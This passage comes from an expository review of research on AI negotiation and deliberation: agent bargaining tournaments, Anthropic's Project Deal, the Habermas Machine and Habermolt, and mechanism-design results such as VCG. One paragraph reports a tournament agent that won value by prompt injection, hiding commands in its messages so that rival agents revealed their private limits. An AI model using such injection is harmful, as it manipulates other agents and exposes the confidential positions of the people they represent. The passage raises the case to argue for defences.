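Here p(a) is the agent's own prediction of how likely it is to make move a, and Q(a) is the value of that move, estimated by simulating the next 15 rounds. β sets how much weight the value gets. piKL uses a record of human habits instead of p(a). These agents didn't need such a record because they learned to predict play from games among random players and then from their own games.

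The agents were small networks trained only on this game, not language models as VentureBeat reported. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could do the same with language models by varying their opponents' instructions or training. This is a reasonable idea, but the experiment did not test it. The agents also had 100 rounds to learn about each other and respond to defection, whereas parties to a founding agreement may have to commit before seeing much of one another's behaviour.

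### Tournaments between bargaining agents

Other researchers have studied ready-made models that bargain after reading instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

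Contestants practised on the sale of a used lamp and on a lease between a landlord and a tenant. The final used the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The job offer was new to the contestants, though hardly new to a language model. The organisers had warned them not to tailor their instructions to the practice cases. The agent with the best combined results reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. Its instructions were to prepare before speaking by listing its goals, setting limits on price, considering what the other side might want and comparing strategies. This general procedure worked across different kinds of negotiation, whereas Concordia's first-round winner did badly when its partners changed.

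Friendly agents made more deals but got less from each one. In the negotiations over several issues, they still scored higher on average because they closed more deals. For example, an agent that closes 80% of its deals for 50 points each averages 40 points, while one that closes 60% for 60 points each averages 36. Agents instructed to be more dominant claimed more in the deals they reached but created less total value for the two sides.

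The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever a counterpart then proposed terms less favourable than those it had revealed, the agent pushed back. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst in the tournament, which cost it the overall win. AI companies that let agents negotiate for them would need protection against such attacks, because an agent's private instructions might include the most the company is willing to concede.

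Bargaining between people and agents can differ from bargaining among agents. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which players negotiate privately, without binding promises, while racing to achieve secret objectives. Some of the more than 1,100 games included people, who preferred simpler deals and kept their word significantly less often than the agents did. Cicero's opponents had also been more willing to lie than Cicero was. People accepted offers without a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for agents. After the researchers adjusted the agents' instructions to account for such differences, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. An agent tuned only against other agents may therefore expect too much honesty and too little haggling from people.

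### Bargaining for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic let its models trade its employees' belongings (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each volunteer's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained without further instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. One person received a snowboard identical to one they already owned, so an agent can learn someone's tastes from a short interview without learning what they need.

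Anthropic ran three other versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

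People barely noticed the disadvantage of being represented by Haiku. On a fairness scale where 4 is even, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. If companies or countries use agents of unequal quality, the weaker side may not realise that it is getting worse terms.

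Project Deal did not compare the agents with employees trading by themselves, so it can't show that the agents improved the results. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, made such a comparison with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours at different amounts. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two decided whether to accept. If the proposer values red chips at 30 cents and green chips at 80 cents, they gain 30 cents by giving seven red for three green. A partner who values both colours at 50 cents gains $2 from the same trade.

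Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's own proposal, and a "delegate" acted for the player. Players could decide every turn whether to use the help. Only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains compared with having no AI. Yet 44% of people preferred the advisor, while 19% preferred the delegate.

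The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own in all three games. But players using the advisor or the coach often changed or ignored its recommendations and went back to trading as people usually do. Players advised by Cicero had also ignored most of its suggested messages. When some players used the delegate, their unassisted counterparts gained 21.6% more, because better offers were available to everyone.

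This experiment is good evidence that AI can make people better off, including people who don't use it. However, the rules, items and values were all fixed in advance, and players could decline any trade they disliked without penalty. Negotiators for a country will presumably insist on reviewing proposals, and that arrangement did not significantly help in the experiment.

### When a scenario is new to the model

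Contamination by web text made the Diplomacy results hard to interpret. It can also affect a newly written scenario, because the web contains accounts of many similar experiments, sometimes including the best strategy.

Changing the names is a weak remedy. Barrie and Törnberg, who argued that agents in the naming game might be reproducing published results, think a model would probably recognise a familiar game's structure even with unusual symbols as labels. Researchers could measure a model's perplexity on the text of a test, since a model may have already seen text that it predicts unusually well. Barrie and Törnberg consider such methods promising but unsettled. They also point out that economics students reach equilibrium more often than other people in some games, so people too may behave differently after reading the research.

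Removing the names and story from a game can reveal how much a model relies on recall. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It handled famous games perfectly. The researchers then asked it for both players' strategies in games presented only as tables of random payoffs.

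The researchers scored each answer by adding up how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply while the other's strategy stayed the same, then dividing by twice the range of payoffs. The score is zero at an equilibrium, and they counted anything below 0.10 as a success. For example, in a game where two players each show heads or tails, the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the first player always shows heads while the second mixes evenly, the second could gain 1 by always showing tails, and the first could gain nothing by switching. The range of payoffs is 2, so the score is 1/4 and the answer fails. If the first player shows heads only 60% of the time, the second could gain just 0.2, so the score is 0.05 and the answer passes.

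| Size of the payoff table | Untrained model | After training on 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 tables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 34% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 18% | 97% |
| 5 × 5 | 2% | 61% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 32% |

These figures count a game as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the trained model solved 33% of the 5 × 5 tables. Showing the untrained model three solved examples made it worse, perhaps because it copied their pattern instead of working out the new answer. The training used fresh random tables at every step, so the model could not have memorised them, and it also improved on tables larger than any it had practised on. Training on small problems can therefore help with bigger ones, provided somebody can compute the correct answers for the small ones.

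Larger models do much better on unfamiliar rules. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to invent two-player card games with betting, varying the deck, the order of play, the chances to peek at an opponent's cards and the scoring. In one game, a pair of jacks adds 3 points, each king subtracts 3, and a card swap is available if one particular player holds a king. Twelve models read the rules of 50 such games and played more than 40,000 matches. On 27 games that the researchers solved exactly, the leading models earned as much as equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost. None of the models had a record of anyone playing these games, though they could still use general knowledge about bluffing and probability.

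This is strong evidence that a language model can reason well about rules it has never seen. But players in these card games, as in two-player Diplomacy, don't need their opponents to have found the same equilibrium, whereas the diners and the AI companies must settle on the same one. Shadarevian and colleagues also tried six games of other types, including a market and a negotiation. The models' ranking in the card games predicted their ranking in these games better than a ranking of general ability did. A test for first-time agreements would need a similar generator of mixed-motive games, in which several agreements are workable and the parties prefer different ones.

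## Finding statements that a divided group will endorse

Unlike players in a game, people who disagree about a public issue have no payoff table and may have no list of options, so someone has to write a proposal that most of them can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that drafts such proposals and tested it on issues it had not been trained on. Their experiments are some of the most direct evidence on how well AI can help with new issues.

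### From written opinions to a group statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe the first version in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Groups of four or five people in the UK saw a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each person had five minutes to type an opinion and the reasons for it, in up to 200 words, without seeing what the others wrote.

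Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then read the question and the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements. A second program, the reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate. A formula called a welfare function combined these predictions into one group score per candidate. The group saw the candidate with the highest score, and each member rated it from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

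The researchers started without any examples of good group statements. They told Chinchilla that a citizens' jury had discussed the question and asked it to write the jury's consensus view. People rated how much they agreed with each statement and, separately, its quality. The researchers trained Chinchilla further on the statements that people thought well written, and trained the reward model on pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently. They did this twice, with 1,524 people in all. They ignored agreement when choosing statements to train Chinchilla on, so that its drafts would keep taking different positions for the reward model to choose between.

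### Whose disagreement counts

Suppose the reward model predicts that three people will give draft X ratings of 7, 7 and 1, and draft Y ratings of 5, 5 and 4. Two people love X and one hates it. Nobody loves Y, but nobody objects to it, since 4 means "neutral". The choice between them depends on the welfare function.

| Welfare function | Draft X (7, 7, 1) | Draft Y (5, 5, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
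| Average rating | 5.00 | 4.67 | X |
| Cube root of the product | 3.66 | 4.64 | Y |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 4 | Y |

All three are cases of one formula, in which uᵢ is the predicted rating of person i and n is the number of people:

W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the average rating. It approaches the nth root of the product of the ratings as α approaches 1, and the lowest rating as α grows without limit. In this example the choice switches from X to Y at an α of about 0.3, so even a mild penalty on inequality is enough to favour Y.

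Bakker and colleagues used the average rating in their main system. In a separate experiment, they also chose statements by the product of the ratings and by the lowest rating, and found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. The ratings from one of the human groups suggest why. Three of its four members opposed a ban on smoking at home and one wanted it. The system's statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home, and the members rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. Without the reward model to choose among drafts, the system wrote a statement supporting a ban in homes with children, which the same people rated 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four rated the chosen statement higher, so every welfare function would rank it higher too.

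People discussing public policy may therefore rarely face a choice like the one between X and Y. Such a choice could be more common among parties dividing something, such as the cost of inspections, where one party's gain is another's loss.

### Keeping whole topics out of training

Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 questions by hand, had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style, and kept 2,922 after checking them. A program sorted these by the similarity of their wording into 110 topics, such as food taxes (an appendix to the paper gives the number of topics as 125). The researchers kept whole topics out of training, a total of 302 questions. This is stricter than holding back single questions, because training on "Should there be a tax on junk food?" already exposes a system to much of what people think about removing tax from groceries.

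In one test, people rated the system's statements alongside opinions written by the other members of their group. The table shows how often they preferred the system's statements.

| Comparison | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the statements against average rating of the opinions | 78% | 76% |
| Favourite statement against favourite opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

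The drop in the second row may be real, since the margins of error overlap only slightly, but people still preferred the system's best statement. The reward model also seems to have worked on unfamiliar topics. Using it to choose among drafts, instead of showing people a single draft, raised the odds of a higher rating by about 13% on familiar topics and 30% on unfamiliar ones. Chance could explain the difference between those figures, but nothing suggests that the reward model's predictions were less useful on unfamiliar topics.

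In the experiment that compared versions of the system, at least one group member disagreed with the rest on 37.1% of unfamiliar questions, compared with 50.6% of familiar ones, perhaps partly because the groups given unfamiliar questions were smaller. The lower rate of disagreement probably did not inflate the system's results, because its advantage over people's own opinions was, if anything, slightly larger on divisive questions.

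The topics were new to the reward model, but they were all matters of British policy derived from the same 152 questions. Chinchilla's training data presumably included web text about most of them. The held-out Overcooked kitchens were similarly close to the training kitchens, since both came from the same generator. The result is good evidence that the system can handle another issue of this type, but weaker evidence that it can handle an issue nobody has yet debated.

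### Why the system needs no examples on the issue

Bakker and colleagues' system asks the people present what they think about smoking, so it doesn't need past surveys on the subject, as a program that predicted opinions from surveys would. It does have to learn from other issues how, in general, a person's written opinion relates to the statements that person will accept. For example, someone who writes that the government has no business in people's homes will probably reject most rules about what happens there, whether they concern smoking or something else.

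To test whether the opinions mattered, the researchers secretly left out one or two of them when generating some statements. The people whose opinions were left out rated those statements 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than those whose opinions were included, although both groups thought the statements equally well written. That difference is modest, so much of the statements' appeal must have come from wording that most people would accept, whatever they had written.

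On divisive questions, the system succeeded 40.8% of the time in producing a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Simpler versions succeeded 32% to 34% of the time. A model with only general knowledge from text can evidently find common ground fairly often, and training on people's reactions to other issues improves its success rate.

Beating the opinions of individual members is a low bar, however, because nobody had written those opinions to win over the group.

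### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compared human mediators with a later version of the system, which they named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher and leading theorist of public debate. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, who knew that an algorithm was writing the statements.

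The Habermas Machine replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. It uses the reward model's predictions to rank the 16 drafts for each person. The Schulze method, a voting rule based on majority contests between pairs of drafts, then picks the winner and prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. This election chooses draft X over draft Y because two of the three people prefer it and the strength of the third person's objection no longer counts.

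In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the drawbacks of adding up ratings. Adding them up assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and it may reward people who overstate how strongly they feel, as the mediator rewarded A in the restaurant example. People can't exaggerate the strength of their preferences in a ranking, though they may still gain by misreporting the order.

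The other main change gives people who dislike the winning statement a chance to respond. Each member privately writes a critique, and the system drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members rank these, then choose between the first winner and the new one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

People preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because it came last, so Tessler and colleagues had 245 more people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which was given the critiques. People ranked that version's statements higher.

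The critiques also helped minorities. The researchers compared the meaning of the texts numerically to estimate how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People who knew this would have a reason to exaggerate their objections. Exaggeration hardly matters in an experiment with nothing at stake, but it could matter a good deal when companies bargain over a text.

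### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The mediator and the machine each wrote a statement based on the members' opinions, without a round of critiques. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

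The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but even after the researchers adjusted for length, people agreed more strongly with the machine's statements than with the mediators'. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

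The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the machine's main advantage is practical, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes. A small win over amateurs is still enough to show that AI can help, because many groups have no mediator at all.

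### Whether people moved closer together

Before and after each session, people rated how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues defined group agreement as the gap between the percentages of people on each side. A group that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. A control group of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation.

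| Participants | Preferred the revised statement | Change in group agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort with the machine | 68% | +8.6 points |
| Second cohort with the machine | 64% | +9.3 points |
| Third cohort with the machine | 66% | +5.9 points |
| Control without mediation | – | −0.5 points |

When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the group's score rises by 40 points, so a rise of eight points is equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth group. This change is small, but it took only about an hour of work on three questions. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Majorities grew more often than minorities did, though minorities also grew on some questions.

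The control shows that reading other people's opinions was not enough to bring groups together. It does not show that the machine works better than a conversation, because nobody in either condition could reply to anyone else. The effect also does not seem to depend on AI. Tessler and colleagues found that views converged in much the same way in rounds where a human mediator's statement had won.

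The researchers again kept some topics entirely out of training, 12 of the 105, and used them to check that the results held on new issues. The three cohorts gave similar results, and agreement rose by nearly six points even in the cohort with the smallest increase. As in the 2022 study, the benefits do not seem to have depended on training examples about the issue being discussed.

Finally, Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Over three weekly sessions, small groups each discussed the same nine questions. Agreement within groups rose about as much as before, and on some questions the groups moved in the same direction. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country,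 but views on Brexit did not change.

If one system mediates every group, a slant in its statements could push them all the same way. The researchers found no significant link between the side the statements favoured and the way people's views shifted, though the estimate was slightly positive. The assembly tested the system with new people but not with new issues, because the researchers had picked topics that participants rated as important while the system was being trained.

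### What stayed familiar

All the participants lived in the UK and discussed British issues in groups of at most five. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think the results are specific to the UK, but they did not test this. They also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the study may have left out the hardest arguments.

Larger groups would bring other problems. Newer models can read a thousand opinions at once, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a statement written to please a thousand people may be short and bland, and that it would be hard to check whether it reflected what those people wrote. They suggest dividing the thousand people into a hundred groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then combining the groups ten at a time, so that people could inspect the statements at every level.

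The most important limit is that the statements had no consequences. Nobody had to pay a tax, open a laboratory to inspectors or explain the result to voters, so the participants had little reason to misstate their views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on sincere opinions and that nobody knows how people would behave if the stakes were real. An AI company's written "opinion" on inspections would be an opening offer drafted by lawyers. A reward model trained on sincere opinions would treat that offer as sincere too, and might predict that the company would reject terms it was privately willing to accept.

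### Is agreement the right goal?

Some political theorists object to the whole approach. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) call the Habermas Machine "deliberation without citizens", because people write to a program that calculates what they will find acceptable, instead of arguing with one another. The two theorists also argue that the machine's designers misread Habermas, who did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the design confines people to writing and rating opinions in private, which leaves them in a secondary role.

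Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ and use it as a starting point for later proposals. For example, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a statement recording that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another could serve as the agenda for its next meeting.

The objection is stronger against using the machine in place of democratic debate than against using it to help parties coordinate. Companies that want common limits need a text that all of them will sign, so agreement is their goal. But the lack of argument could be a drawback for them too. Negotiators sometimes change their minds when someone shows them that a proposal won't work, and the Habermas Machine does no fact-checking. If everyone in the group is wrong about what inspectors can detect, the statement will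 probably be wrong as well.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández also criticise how the researchers chose the questions. A language model generated them from examples of existing controversies, so they reflect what people have already argued about, and the model could not raise an issue that nobody yet regards as controversial. This is close to the objection from missing examples, but it applies to the experiments more than to the mediator, since a group can write its own question. The mediator still can't detect when the group has asked the wrong question.

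### From endorsement to action

A statement that everyone endorses does not commit anyone to anything. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) warn against treating such statements as binding decisions. They argue that a group has no single will for a program to find, because the result always depends partly on how someone designed the procedure. They would use the statements to help people see where they stand and where they might go.

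Tessler, Evans and colleagues take a similar view and describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to change, approve or reject. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a machine could mediate while several parties negotiate the text of a document, perhaps only in the first phase. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes safeguards for such systems. The program would show which contributions led to each clause, participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and nothing would count as agreed until people had ratified it. Zaghouani has not yet tested this design, but negotiators would probably insist on something like it.

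People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea without having seen any statements, so some might change their minds after trying it. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern such deliberation.

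Oleart and Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025 that the Habermas Machine had been used only in experiments. Related tools have been used more with the public. Stanford University's online platform moderates video discussions automatically, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators. Stanford has also worked with technology companies to collect people's views on AI agents through the platform. But the platform mainly manages the conversation, which is easier than writing a statement that a divided group will accept.

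### Sending an agent instead

Even with a fast mediator, people have to write opinions, read drafts and come back to criticise them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, points out in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that a citizens' assembly takes several weekends and has room for only a few dozen people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website meant to remove this limit by letting AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Bakker, who worked on both earlier systems, is a co-author.

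An agent on Habermolt first interviews its user and saves what it learns. It then regularly checks the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method picks the winner, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user corrects something. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

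This removes the step of asking people about the issue itself, which made the earlier systems work on new issues. An agent has to guess its user's view from an interview about other things, and the guesses seem to depend heavily on the language model. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Knowing more about the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

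Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the gap is consistent with the naming game, where copies of a model agreed partly because they were already biased towards the same names. If AI companies sent agents built on similar models to explore a deal, the agents might agree quickly for the same reason, and the companies could mistake this for agreement among themselves.

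Users are supposed to catch such errors. They can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, but some probably never read it.

Low and colleagues also examined whether the winning statements were specific enough to act on. They compared the site's method with nine other ways of producing a statement across ten discussions, using two language models as judges. For representativeness, each judge decided whether the statement or a baseline came closer to each user's views, so the baseline scores 0.50 by definition. On the specificity scale, 1 means a pure principle, 2 a direction without details, 4 a commitment that names who must do what, and 5 a drafted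 policy.

| Method | Representativeness (GPT / Claude as judge) | Specificity (GPT / Claude as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model reads all the opinions and writes a statement (baseline) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| The same, with an instruction to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between specificity and representativeness, because naming an actor or a deadline takes a position that some agents won't endorse. The evidence depends heavily on the judge. GPT judged the specific statements much less representative than the site's own, but Claude judged them nearly as representative. With only ten discussions and no human judges, it is hard to know which judgment is right.

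Both judges rated Habermolt's own statements as vague. A pact among AI companies would have to score at least 4 on this scale. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement in more detail. The parties would then have to decide whether they still endorsed it, and they might find that they had agreed only because the original left out the details.

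## Rules whose guarantees need no past data

Parties to a real agreement, unlike the people in the Habermas Machine experiments, often have a reason to misstate their views, so a mechanism that relies on their reports has to make honesty worthwhile. Economists can sometimes prove algebraically that a mechanism does this for every possible set of preferences. The proof therefore applies to new parties without any data on what earlier ones wanted.

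### Charging each party for the loss it causes

The best-known example is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule. Each party reports how much money each option is worth to it. The rule picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each party an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose A values project X at 10, B and C value project Y at 6 and 7, and each values the other project at 0. Y wins by 13 to 10.

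| Party | What the others would get without this party | What the others get now | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Without B, X would win by 10 to 7, and A and C would get 10 between them. With B, Y wins and they get only 7, so B pays the difference of 3. By the same reasoning, C pays 4. A doesn't change the outcome, so it pays nothing.

B ends up with 6 − 3 = 3 and can't improve on that by lying. If B reports anything above 3, Y still wins and B still pays 3, because the payment depends only on what the others report. If B reports less than 3, X wins and B gets nothing. A could make X win by reporting more than 13, but would then pay 13 for a project worth 10 to A.

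The general proof is short. Write v(x) for what option x is really worth to one party, R(x) for the total that the others report for x, and h for what the others would get if that party were absent. The party pays h − R(x), so its payoff is

v(x) + R(x) − h

The party cannot affect h, so it wants the option with the highest v(x) + R(x). The mechanism picks that option if the party reports v honestly. This holds whatever the values are and whether or not the others are honest.

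The mediator in the second restaurant game had no such protection, and A gained by claiming that Luigi's was worth 3. Under VCG, A would get a dinner worth 2 by telling the same lie but would have to pay 1. That would leave A with 1, the same as an honest report would. But the payment leaves A with less than a simple coin toss, from which each diner could expect 1.5.

The parties cannot just hand the money back to one another, because that may give them a new reason to lie. If A received B's and C's payments, A would get 7 by being honest, but could get 11 by reporting 12 for project X, which would raise those payments to 5 and 6.

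### When two parties lie together

Suppose B and C agree to report 11 each. Y still wins, and it would now beat X by 11 to 10 even if either B or C were absent. Neither report changes the outcome, so both pay nothing. Neither has a reason to break the deal, because each pays nothing whatever they report, as long as the other reports 11.

In this case the right project still wins, and only the payments disappear. But if Y were worth just 2 each to B and C, the same reports would still make it win, and A would lose a project worth 10 so that B and C could gain 4 in total. The proof still holds, because it shows only that no one can gain by lying alone, and B and C lied together.

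A guarantee holds only if the parties behave as it assumes. VCG also assumes that they know what each option is worth to them in money and can pay what they owe. Companies choosing among inspection schemes might meet those conditions, but they could also belong to the same investors or have other reasons to coordinate their reports, which VCG's guarantee does not cover.

### A bargaining failure that data cannot remove

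VCG has another problem when two parties trade. Suppose a seller values an item at 6 and a buyer values it at 10. The buyer pays 6 because that is what the seller loses by giving up the item, and the seller receives 10 because that is what the item is worth to the buyer. Someone outside the trade has to supply the remaining 4.

A fixed price avoids the subsidy. If the price is 8 and either side can refuse, neither has a reason to lie. But when the seller's value is 5 and the buyer's is 7, the buyer refuses, and they miss a trade at 6 that would have made both better off.

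In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules fully solves this problem. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) lists four properties that a mechanism cannot combine:

- Neither side gains by misreporting its value.
- The two sides trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
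- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

The theorem applies when the possible values overlap, a condition that *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) states exactly. If everyone knew that the seller's value was below 5 and the buyer's above 6, a price of 5.50 would always work. When the ranges overlap, each side can hope for a better price by hiding how much it wants the deal, so some good deals fail.

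More data would not remove this failure. The theorem holds even if the designer knows exactly how likely each value is, as if from an unlimited record of past trades. The designer still wouldn't know what this particular buyer thinks the item is worth, and the buyer has a reason to conceal it. Two AI companies could therefore fail to reach a deal that would benefit both, even with a mediator that had studied a thousand similar pacts.

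However, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best feasible mechanism always secures at least half of the gains that perfect trading would bring on average, provided the two values are independent. No higher guarantee is possible, though the mechanism does better in many cases. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best mechanism lets the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and it secures 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84%. Past data is useful here because, to find the best mechanism, a designer has to know how likely different values are.

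### Fair representation among statements nobody has listed

In all these examples, the parties know their options before they start, but parties working out a new kind of agreement do not. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines a language model that can write new options with a proof about how to choose among them. The paper points out that British voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could choose only to stay in the European Union or leave it, although an arrangement in between might have had more support.

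Their process produces a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents a group's range of opinion. It uses a model to answer two kinds of query. For a discriminative query, the model estimates how highly a given person would rate a given statement. For a generative query, it tries to write a new statement that a certain number of people in a given set would rate as highly as possible.

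Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements, each representing 20 people. The process queries the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, then assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it. It repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on until everyone has a statement.

If the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. A slate violates this condition if at least 20 people would all give some other statement a certain rating or higher, but all rate their assigned statements below that rating. The other statement can be anything someone could write, not just one from a list.

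To see why the process works, suppose that such a group exists and that all its members would rate some missing statement at 5 or higher. Just before the process first assigns a member of the group to a statement, the whole group is still available, so at least one possible statement has 20 ratings of 5 or higher. The generative query must then return a statement that does at least as well, and everyone assigned to it rates it at 5 or higher. That includes the group member, who was supposed to be assigned a statement they rate below 5, so no such group can exist.

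The model has to take in many people's views at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model can read only 16 people's views at a time, no process can guarantee fair representation in this example, however many questions it asks. Such results rely on cases where small groups each have statements that only they like, which make the more popular ones hard to find. Real opinions probably have more structure. With enough structure, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population.

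### What happens when the model makes mistakes

Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy, using GPT-4o to answer the queries. In August 2024, 100 US residents wrote about their views and rated five example statements. The process turned their answers into a slate of five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

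Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to make the average rating as high as possible. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to read all the original answers and write five statements directly.

| Result among the new participants | Full process | GPT-4o writing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
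| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group that a statement on the other slate would have served better | 5 | 9 |

The process and the direct request both did well, and both benefited from matching people to statements after they had given their ratings. Neither slate left a group of 20 with a valid complaint, at least when the researchers compared it with the other slate. Most of the benefit in this trial evidently came from GPT-4o's ability to summarise opinions, and the process adds protection for cases where GPT-4o summarises them poorly.

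The protection it gives depends on the queries. When the researchers hid one of a person's five ratings and had GPT-4o predict it, the prediction was off by an average of 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, GPT-4o's predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was poor at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers used a separate clustering program to find them. They then judged the resulting statements by GPT-4o's predicted ratings, which are weaker evidence than ratings from people.

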